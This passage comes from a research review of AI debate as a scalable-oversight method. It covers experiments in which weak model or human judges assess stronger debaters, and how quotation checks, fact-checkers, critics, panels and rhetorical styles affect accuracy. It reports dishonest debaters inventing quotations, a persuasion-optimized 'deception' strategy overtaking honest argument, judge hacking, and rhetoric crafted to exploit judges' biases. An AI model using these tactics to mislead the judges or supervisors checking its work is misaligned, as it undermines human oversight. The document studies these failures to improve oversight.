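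There is less evidence that the back-and-forth matters. When Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six, model judges were most accurate after one or two. In the first round, neither debater has seen the other's argument, so neither can rebut it. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds didn't raise accuracy either. For model judges at least, much of the benefit seems to come from reading evidence selected by two sides with opposite interests, rather than from reading their replies to each other.

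### How much depends on the quotations

Khan and colleagues tested the role of quotations by running debates in which GPT-4-Turbo could use only quotations, only its own arguments, or both, as in the normal debates. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone. It was least accurate with arguments alone, because debaters with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Consultancy followed the same pattern. The researchers kept the arguments because people find an exchange of quotations alone unnatural to read.

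On balance, the debaters' own words helped the wrong side. This fits what Parrish and colleagues had found with human writers, whose excerpts helped judges but whose arguments did not. It also fits what the human judges reported, since 81 percent of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. The truth advantage in these debates seems to come more from access to evidence that nobody can fake than from better reasoning.

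The quotation tool may also account for some of the widening gap in the tournament. GPT-4-Turbo, the most persuasive model, used mostly verified quotations, while weaker debaters more often made quotations up. Sampling also raised the number of verified quotations. Debaters that quoted accurately therefore earned high ratings, partly because the judge had instructions to penalise those that didn't. If the judge had had no way to check quotations, a debater that invented them fluently might have earned the same rating. The test with and without quotations used a single debater, so it cannot show whether the gap would still widen without the tool.

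The choice of questions matters for the same reason. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every test reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and considered it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the readers with just 45 seconds had answered it correctly. The resulting questions are hard to answer at a glance, but a careful reader can settle them from a few thousand words. The debater with the correct answer could nearly always find support in the text.

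Even in this set, no quotation could easily demonstrate the correct answer in 26 percent of the failed debates, and in 14 percent the reader had to infer it from hints. Many questions a supervisor would want to ask, such as whether a proposed experiment is sound, may be more like these than like the rest of the set. But the selection did not favour the truth in every respect. Khan and colleagues chose the most tempting wrong answer for each question because debaters assigned less tempting ones tended to give up.

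### When a few checks are worse than none

The quotation tool checks everything automatically, but in practice a supervisor may have time to check only a few claims and must decide which ones. A small 2026 experiment tested this situation with invented worlds, which no model could have read about in training.

The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents and 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economic position of a state called the Ossene Compact. The correct answer was that the blockade had strengthened it by forcing the Compact to learn to smelt iron. Each question also came with a plausible wrong answer, in this case that the Compact had lost its tin supply and had to adopt an inferior metal at great cost.

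Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, read the description and debated each question three times. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller Llama with 8 billion parameters. It couldn't read the description, but after the debate it could submit a limited number of factual claims to a fact-checker. This was another copy of the large model, which had the description and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The debater with the wrong answer won this share of the debates:

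| Claims the judge could check | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Small judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

With two checks, the large judge sided with the falsehood in about 30 of 318 debates, compared with six with none. It did better than with no checks only when it had 20, and that figure comes from just 39 debates.

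The experimenter read the debates that the judges had got right without fact-checks but wrong with them. In about 60 percent of the large judge's cases, the judge had picked a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checker had rejected it. One such claim was that a government had paid a penalty of 200 weight units of iron "without dispute". The description mentions the payment but not whether anyone disputed it. The fact-checker answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed", which made the honest debater look like a liar.

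The small judge usually made a different mistake. In about 80 percent of the cases it got wrong, it checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and concluded that the debater's whole case was sound. A better fact-checker would not prevent this. The quotation tool has the same weakness, as the debate about Paul in Tangier shows.

The experiment is too small to show how common such failures are. The three debates on each question are not independent, and the small judge's increase from 18.6 to 21.4 percent with a single check could easily be chance. It is more puzzling that the large judge was right 98 percent of the time with no checks, because Khan and colleagues had warned that without verification a debater could invent a different story.

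One possible reason is that these debaters invented little. In the published transcript about the blockade, the dishonest debater accepts most of the facts and argues about their importance. A judge might also prefer the correct answer to that question simply because it cites exact figures and the wrong one cites none. The experimenter did not test a judge that saw only the question and the two answers, so nobody can say how much of the 98 percent came from the debates.

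### The 2024 scores in hindsight

The scores of 88 and 76 percent come from experiments with 2023 models, which are now far behind the best. Repeating the experiment with newer models isn't enough to update the scores, because a stronger model might recall the answers from training. The stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had been trained on them. Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 48 percent without help, so it evidently could not recall the answers, but anyone using a stronger judge would have to test for this first.

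In a small replication, debate again helped the judge more than a single consultant did. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, ran Khan and colleagues' published code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no selection of the most persuasive arguments from a set of candidates. The judge got 40 percent right without help and 82.5 percent with debate. It got 97.5 percent right when a consultant argued for the correct answer and 32.5 percent when one argued for the wrong answer, an average of 65 percent. (Fleming's table gives 57.5 percent, apparently because of an addition error.) The judge thus followed a wrong consultant about two-thirds of the time, even without that selection.

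Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, tested the trend by improving the debaters' instructions instead of selecting individual arguments. They used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 models and began with 35 short instructions in seven families, including logical argument, appeals to authority and deception (for example, "You invent data"). Debaters using these instructions competed in debates about QuALITY stories. After each round of competition, the researchers dropped the lower-rated half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations.

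Debaters with higher ratings again led to more accurate judges, with a correlation of 0.892. That correlation is less impressive than it looks because it comes from the smallest model and ten training questions, and the debaters included a family that Reedi and colleagues had deliberately kept incompetent. Some of the correlation may only reflect that a judge learns little from two incompetent debaters.

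The contest between the families is more worrying. In the example that Reedi and colleagues describe in detail, logical argument led for most of the run, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. This is compatible with the rise in accuracy because each debater argued both sides, and a debater can invent data to support a correct answer too. But selecting for persuasiveness can reward lying even while judges are becoming more accurate, so Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only goal.

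Khan and colleagues found no general benefit from debate when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Carro and colleagues later reviewed the experiments up to 2026 and concluded that, without hidden information, judges who hear a debate do not consistently do better than judges who answer alone.

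## Debates in which a weaker model sees the whole problem

In the reading experiments, a debater could help the judge simply by quoting a passage the judge had not seen. But people who supervise advanced AI will often have the same material as the system and still be unable to work out the answer. To imitate this, researchers show the whole problem to a weaker model, which judges a debate between stronger models. The judge can check any claim that is within its ability. It can also answer without help, so a debate is useful only if the judge does better with it than alone.

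### Nine sets of questions and four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind ran the first broad test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections. For three collections, they hid a text from the judge, as Khan and colleagues had done. For the other six, which included school mathematics, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and questions about images, the judge saw everything. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers usually picked the wrong one at random from the incorrect options rather than choosing the most tempting.

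Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the arguing, over three rounds. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open-weight Gemma 7B.

Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, with or without a hidden text. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is easy to beat, because a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. On the text-only questions with nothing hidden, debate had little or no benefit over answering alone for the two judges they give most weight to. GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = .037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = .1). Gemma 7B did worse with debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues give these two results less weight because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the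 debaters.

The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Half were about logic puzzles, which state some rules and facts and ask whether a conclusion follows. In 11 of these 12 debates the judge made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. Irving and colleagues' theorem assumes that the judge rules correctly on the last small step, which this judge often failed to do. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater interpreted it in a way that suited its answer.

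Telling judges to reason step by step before ruling did not help, and sometimes made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning over better reasoning from the debaters. They also think some training in judging could improve the results, because developers mostly tune models to answer questions directly.

### When the debater chooses its side

A model in training would normally defend the answer it thinks is right, and a weak judge might approve its mistakes. Kenton and colleagues studied this risk by picking out the sessions in which a speaker was assigned the same answer the model gave when asked directly. They call these sessions open debate and open consultancy. On text-only questions with nothing hidden from the judge, the model's preferred answer was correct 84 percent of the time.

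In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the correct ones. When judges could see the whole problem, the best debate judge was about as accurate with either method, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

A judge that approves every answer is right 84 times out of 100, which is hard to improve on. If an opponent's objections lead a judge to reject a tenth of the correct answers, it loses about eight points and must catch more than half of the 16 wrong answers to do better overall. Debate could still be the better training method, since approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

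### A smaller benefit from stronger debaters

Kenton and colleagues also repeated Khan and colleagues' test of whether more persuasive debaters gain a larger advantage from arguing for the correct answer. They rated five debaters on their opening arguments alone: the four models, plus a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that chose the best of four drafts. All five had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer. This advantage seemed to grow slightly with the debater's overall rating when the text was hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, there was no clear trend, and judges' accuracy depended less on which model was debating.

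Even the steady advantage may have little to do with the arguments, because a judge that sees the whole problem may already lean towards the correct answer.

*Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, also from 2024, likewise found that the link between persuasiveness and accuracy disappeared when the judge lacked reasoning ability rather than information. Judges tended to favour debaters like themselves, so a debater's rating can partly reflect its resemblance to the judge. GPT-3.5 sided most often with GPT-3.5, and the smaller of two Llama 2 models sided most often with the larger one.

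### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found larger gains with a different design in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads it and states whether it agrees and why. After two rounds in which both speak, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend an answer it considers wrong. In the comparison condition, a form of open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

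The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The team's later online post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added competition mathematics.

They scored judges by macro-F1, because most solutions were correct and a judge that approves everything would look accurate. For correct and wrong solutions separately,

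F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For wrong solutions, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall is the share of wrong solutions it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. If 60.8 percent of solutions are correct, a judge that approves all of them is 60.8 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.378, because its F1 for wrong solutions is zero.

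The table gives the judge's macro-F1 after seeing only the solution, after consultancy, and after debate. The last column gives the gain in ordinary accuracy from consultancy to debate, in percentage points.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
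| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 |

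Debate beat consultancy by a statistically significant margin, 2.5 points or more, in five of the eight rows. It compares less favourably with showing judges the solution alone. In mathematics, all three judges did worse after reading the consultant's speeches than after reading only the solution. With debate, gpt-oss did about as well as with the solution alone (0.746 against 0.750), while the smaller Qwen pair still did worse than with the solution alone, though better than with consultancy.

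On code and logic, debate's gains over consultancy came mainly from rejecting wrong solutions. With Opus on the grid puzzles, the judge approved a wrong solution in 16 percent of all cases when it saw only the solution, 28 percent after consultancy and 18 percent after debate. It rejected a correct solution in 21, 3 and 1 percent of cases, respectively. The proposer's explanation helped the judge recognise correct solutions but also led it to approve more wrong ones, and the critic prevented most of these extra approvals.

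### When the critic knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under a condition with two parts. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Their error counts for code and logic illustrate the first part:

| Debaters / judge | Judge's errors, solution only | Critic's errors | Judge's errors after debate |
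|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 9% | 8% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 37% | 22% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 22% | 11% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 17% | 20% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 25% | 24% | 22% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge did alone, and debate brought the judge to about the critic's level. In the other two pairs, the critic was at most slightly better than the judge.

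A stronger model does not necessarily have a useful advantage over its judge. All the debaters solved more problems than their judges and were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but two of the five critics gave little useful help.

To test the second part of the condition, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of transcripts and note whether the judge did any checking of its own. When the judges that benefited from debate reached correct verdicts, they had checked in at least 78 percent of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic but only 16 to 31 percent with one. The small Qwen judge's rate also fell, from 61–67 percent to 25–53 percent.

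One programming problem shows how a judge can use a critic well. The task was to build a tree whose branch sizes add up to a given total, and the proposer's program accepted some totals too small for any tree. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the smallest possible total, the judge wrote a new test with three nodes. The program accepted a total of three, although the smallest possible total for a tree of that size is five.

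The gpt-oss judge approved, with 99 percent confidence, a program that gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The critic had named that input, but the judge responded with a table of checks that attributed to the program a special rule for zero that it did not have.

The evidence that checking is a separate requirement is weak, because both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairs. The gpt-oss critic made more errors than the judge did alone, so there was little signal to use, although Elasky and colleagues describe the null results in those pairs as failures to use the critic's signal. With only five pairs, the gap between critic and judge could explain the whole pattern.

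Changing the judge gives better evidence that the capability gap matters. Elasky and colleagues had the larger Qwen model judge the same code debates. Its macro-F1 after consultancy was 0.805, compared with 0.692 for the smaller model, but its score after debate was 0.837, almost the same as the smaller model's. The benefit of debate over consultancy therefore shrank from 14 points to about three. Simpler instructions halved the benefit for the smaller judge, to seven points, again because consultancy scores rose. With both the larger judge and the simpler instructions, the benefit was two points, which could be due to chance.

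In the team's previous experiments, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Elasky and Nakasako reported these results in February 2026 in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*. The debaters were smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini. When two of them proposed different programs and both were wrong, the judge was right 11 percent of the time after debate and 62 percent of the time after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako thought that seeing two confident debaters led judges to conclude that one must be right.

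The later paper instead attributes this to faulty programming questions. One task asked for a series of dates from a start date to an end date, inclusive, but the test expected one date too few, so a judge that approved a program that followed the instructions was marked wrong. The researchers found problems in 57 percent of the 1,140 tasks in the original collection and switched to other programming problems.

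### How far judges defer

If judges really checked the critic's claims, they should often notice when the critic is wrong. The post gives each judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly, when the critic was right and when it was wrong:

| Debaters / judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
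| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

A judge that always copied the critic would score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong, so these judges did not defer completely. But the larger Qwen judge did worse than chance when its critic was wrong, although it had been instructed to check the solution itself. Elasky and colleagues conclude that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

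The drop also occurs partly because critics tend to be wrong on hard questions, which the judge would struggle with anyway. This makes comparisons between pairs misleading. The critic and judge always came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots that a judge from another developer would not have.

The larger Qwen judge showed some checking in at least 94 percent of its correct verdicts on code, but its recall fell the most. Evidently, a judge that writes out a check does not necessarily base its verdict on it.

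The speeches after the critic's first statement added little. In the three pairs that benefited on code and logic, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. A single critique therefore gives nearly all of the benefit with fewer speeches, at least when nobody is training the debaters. In a later training experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra rebuttal turn did help when the researchers weakened the judge.

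### Whether this is still debate

A commenter on the post, Julian, objected that a critic free to agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that grades answers with some assistance. Julian argued that research on scalable oversight needs to test debates in which the speakers really oppose each other, and that otherwise it is "just playing around with scaffolding methods".

The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and a judge approves solutions at random, 50 percent of them after debate and 90 percent after consultancy. Its macro-F1 would be 0.50 after debate and about 0.40 after consultancy, although it would be right half the time in both cases.

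Elasky and colleagues answered the statistical objection convincingly. On code, the larger Qwen pair's judge approved 79.0 percent of solutions after debate and 86.4 percent after consultancy. Random judges with those approval rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, about one point apart, but the actual scores were 14 points apart. Their accuracy figures, in the table above, also show significant gains in the same five rows.

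But they agreed that their format is not adversarial. In their scoring scheme for future training, the proposer and critic both lose if they agree on a wrong solution, and they compete for reward only when they disagree. The researchers plan to test both this scheme and a strictly competitive one in training.

### Following the better expert

Elasky and colleagues' experiment shows that a weak judge can benefit from the opinion of a more skilled critic that tries to be accurate. It cannot measure an advantage for truthful arguments, because the critic always gives its own opinion rather than arguing an assigned side. If the judge ends up about as accurate as the critic, a supervisor who trusts the critic could just ask it for a verdict.

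Debate is supposed to work even when the judge can't trust the critic to be honest. Judges in this experiment accepted many of the critics' honest mistakes. A deceptive critic could pick the objections that the judge was least able to check.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested debates between models that actually disagreed. It used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had independently given different answers, exactly one of them correct. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model defended its own answer over five turns, and a much weaker model that saw the question judged the debate.

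The judges chose correctly 49.2 percent of the time on average, slightly less than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin between the two debaters' answers. Alone, they had scored 19.6 percent. The debates had narrowed the options to two but gave the correct side no overall advantage. Results varied with the questions. Judges were right 69 percent of the time in one set of science debates, but only 33 percent in one set on the hardest questions. They did better, at 57.0 percent, when the two models made their cases without seeing each other's arguments.

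Jiang and colleagues' own method lets the models change their answers and try to agree, and it raised accuracy to 62.1 percent. The judge contributed almost nothing to this gain. In a check where GPT-4o-mini was the judge, it adopted the models' joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always siding with the more accurate model in each pair would have scored higher, at 64.6 percent.

In these experiments, weak judges gained more from following a better-informed adviser than from telling true arguments from false ones. Following the adviser helps only if the adviser is honest, and Jiang and colleagues accept that a fundamentally dishonest model could defeat both debate and their own method.

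## Judges with false beliefs and judges swayed by style

A judge may already believe the wrong answer before a debate begins, as Irving and colleagues feared. A judge may also respond to a debater's style rather than the evidence. Human supervisors are likely to have both weaknesses, and either could cancel a truthful debater's advantage.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) provided the earlier and more encouraging evidence. The study recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks. OpenAI's GPT-4o made all the arguments and could cite scientific sources, and the judges could question it between rounds.

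Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent across 448 debates and fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent, across 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups.

However, the sceptics were almost as accurate as the others to begin with (62 percent against 64). The claims were too specific to judge from a general view of the pandemic, and a sceptic may find the one about cloth masks easier to accept than a believer in masks would. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who distrust the mainstream account than about people who start out wrong. The debaters also had sources that the judges had not read, as in the reading experiments.

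### People who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues looked for judges who actually held false beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, and first asked each participant a general question. Someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will also tend to get more specific questions wrong, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research into them. The correct answer is that it banned them. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific question. The experiment had five versions and 507 participants in total.

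In the main version, 92 people read a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = .028). Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The consultant still made them more confident, by 16 points on a 100-point scale.

The 16-point gain from debate is probably too high, because those 92 people happened to start well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Another 232 people, in two groups, read debates of the same kind before discussing them with others. Accuracy rose by 11 points in one group and by four in the other. Across all 324 readers, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent, with 58 people correcting a wrong answer and 25 abandoning a correct one. This gain of about ten points is smaller than the published one but much less likely to be due to luck.

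The published figures from both experiments also make it possible to work out how often people changed their minds in each direction:

| Experiment | Harmful revisions | Beneficial revisions |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 15% | 45% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| Scientific developments, debate | 16% | 35% |
| Scientific developments, consultancy | 44% | 41% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy was that judges who were already right mostly stayed right; it corrected no more wrong answers. In a debate, someone defends the answer the judge already holds, while a consultant with the wrong answer argues unopposed. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, consultants who argued against a judge's correct answer changed the judge's mind 51 percent of the time. Consultants with the correct answer persuaded 75 percent of mistaken judges, so truth had an advantage even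 without a debate.

People with a false general belief were not much harder to correct than people with a true one. Across Carro and colleagues' three groups of debate readers, those with a false belief corrected 33 percent of their wrong answers, compared with 38 percent for those with a true belief. But the readers with a false belief started with far more wrong answers. Their accuracy rose from 28 to 44 percent, so the debater arguing for the truth still usually lost. A supervisor who looked only at who won would conclude that debate had failed, even though it made these readers more accurate.

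Carro and colleagues required each debater to stay consistent with its general position, so one copy of Opus had to argue as if, say, supersonic aircraft did not exist. Opus presumably had information to the contrary, which may also have weakened its case for the false claims.

Some supervisors will get their false beliefs from the AI itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75 percent of the time, and told them the model was usually right. Half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who checked GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

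### Model judges given a belief

Carro and colleagues put the same debates before language models. Without further instructions, the models knew most of the answers, so few of them started out wrong. The researchers therefore also ran each judge with instructions to hold the true general belief and with instructions to hold the false one. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate, in percent:

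| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |

In the first column, only GPT-5.2's improvement is statistically significant (p = .044). Sonnet fell from 84.4 to 76.6 percent with a consultant.

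The last column shows no common pattern. Debate corrected some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors but moved GPT-5.2 further toward its assigned false belief. These figures are hard to interpret because the judges were instructed both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may have been unpersuaded or may have been playing its assigned role, whereas human judges with false beliefs actually held them.

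Three small open-weight models were less accurate after the debates even with no assigned belief. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, while the declines of the other two could be due to chance. Gemma mostly sided with whichever argument came first. It was right 68 percent of the time when the argument for the correct claim came first, and 27 percent of the time when that argument came second.

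The paper's title contrasts humans, who correct their judgments through debate, with weaker models, which do not. The contrast holds for the change in accuracy but not for final accuracy. The five larger models in the table ended between 79 and 96 percent when they had no assigned belief, while people ended at 59 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models' training data probably already included the relevant facts. The debates could therefore add little information but could still mislead the models.

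Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more accurate when they gave it the background and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After a debate, it was right 78.5 percent of the time with such a persona and 69.8 percent without one. Assigned beliefs evidently don't always make a judge less accurate, although a general belief did not dictate the answer on those claims, as with the human sceptics.

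### Panels of judges

A debater that learns one judge's weaknesses could win by exploiting them, which researchers call judge hacking. Several theorists have proposed juries as protection, since judges with different weaknesses are harder to fool all at once. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven models. Each panel read a debate and then discussed it over three rounds. The researchers assigned some members the true belief and the rest the false one, so that one side or the other had a majority of one.

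In uniform panels, where every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion mainly made the judges conform. In panels of three, a judge who held the minority view after the debate changed its answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these rates were 54 and 5 percent, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent.

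The truth seemed to make conformity worse. Minority judges with the true belief gave up the correct answer more often than minority judges with the false belief adopted it. Diverse panels, which mixed five different models, reversed the pattern:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Incorrect minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
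| Three, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The evidence that falsehoods were more persuasive in uniform panels is weak. Carro and colleagues tested the gap in panels of three, and it was far from significant after they corrected for the number of tests (p = .55). When the analysis adjusted for confidence, correct judges' odds of giving way were about twice those of incorrect judges, but that difference was not significant either (p = .22). There is strong evidence that judges conformed (p < .001).

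The difference between uniform and diverse panels is clear with seven judges (p < .001) but not with three (p = .21). Even with seven, diversity of models may not be the cause. The diverse judges also had different demographic personas, and those given the false belief adopted it less fully than the copies of Sonnet did, which would make it easier to give up. The evidence that discussion helps diverse seven-judge panels is firmer, with accuracy rising from 58 to 64 percent (p = .006).

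After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy stayed at about 62 percent, but their confidence rose by five points. Voting without discussion looked better. The researchers sorted participants into groups of three after the fact, and the groups' majority answers were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it.

Voting amplifies whatever tendency the voters already have. If three judges err independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

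3p² − 2p³.

A majority vote can correct scattered errors, but it makes errors that most judges share worse. If three judges decide independently and each is right 59 percent of the time, their majority will be right 63 percent of the time. If each is right only 44 percent of the time, like the judges with a false general belief, the majority will be right 41 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues' groups with a majority of such judges ended at 41.7 percent.

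### Rhetoric aimed at the judge

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) tested style separately from truth. The debates were about four detective stories with known solutions, which the judges had not read. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect readers had most often blamed. In one story, a diamond necklace vanishes during a party. The correct side could point to marks that a guest's pointed heels had left in the carpet, and the other side to a colonel's large coat pockets.

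Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for 68 debates in all. In each altered debate, a model rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals in a style meant to exploit a known bias. The four styles were leaning on the facts presented first, adding length, using technical-sounding language, and reasoning fallaciously. The rewritten side accused the culprit in half of the altered debates and the innocent suspect in the other half.

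Each of 369 people judged one debate. The styles shifted their verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). Liu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the verdicts and estimated that people chose the first speaker 69.3 percent of the time when that speaker used the style and 52.0 percent when the opponent did. The shift is half the difference between these two estimates.

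The four styles had similar estimated effects, from 7.1 to 11.1 points. With only 72 to 76 people judging each, none was statistically significant by itself.

Liu and colleagues screened the altered debates before showing them to people. They had six language models judge each one, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side, compared with its verdict on the plain debate, and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of style after screening, and unscreened rhetoric might have less effect. But training a debater to win would select arguments in a similar way, and arguments chosen for their effect on models did move people.

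People chose the first speaker in 71 percent of the plain debates and in 67 percent of the debates where the first speaker used one of the styles. The styles made a visible difference only for the second speaker, whose share rose from 29 to 50 percent. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so the imbalance between the speakers may be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63 percent of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second, which they attribute to a bias towards the first speaker. But each story kept the same order throughout, so the comparison is between two stories and two others. The stories in which the correct side went first may have been easier.

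### Help for either side, or an edge for falsehood

The styles helped correct and incorrect sides about equally. The published counts imply that people chose the correct side in about 60 percent of debates when it used one of the styles, 43 percent when its opponent did, and 51 percent when neither did. Using a style therefore raised a side's win rate by eight or nine points, whether that side was right or wrong, and overall accuracy was 51 or 52 percent with or without the styles.

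If a style helps both sides equally, its effect should cancel out when both use it. A style that helps the wrong side more would be a more serious problem. Suppose a style added 9 points for a debater with the correct answer and 20 for one with the wrong answer. If both used it, the debater with the correct answer would lose about 11 points relative to the opponent, and training both to be more persuasive would make the judge less accurate.

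Liu and colleagues found no sign of such an edge, but their experiment was not designed to detect one. They never let both sides use a style in the same debate, and with about 150 people in each half of the comparison and 72 in the plain debates, they could have missed a sizeable edge. The correct side won only 51 percent of the plain debates, so the results show that style can change the outcome when the two sides are evenly matched, but not whether it can overcome a strong case.

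Even a style that works equally well for both sides can make the correct side less likely to win if only its opponent is willing to use it. A model trained to be honest, for example, might avoid fallacies and needless jargon while its opponent uses them. When only the incorrect side used such a style in these debates, the correct side won 43 percent of the time.

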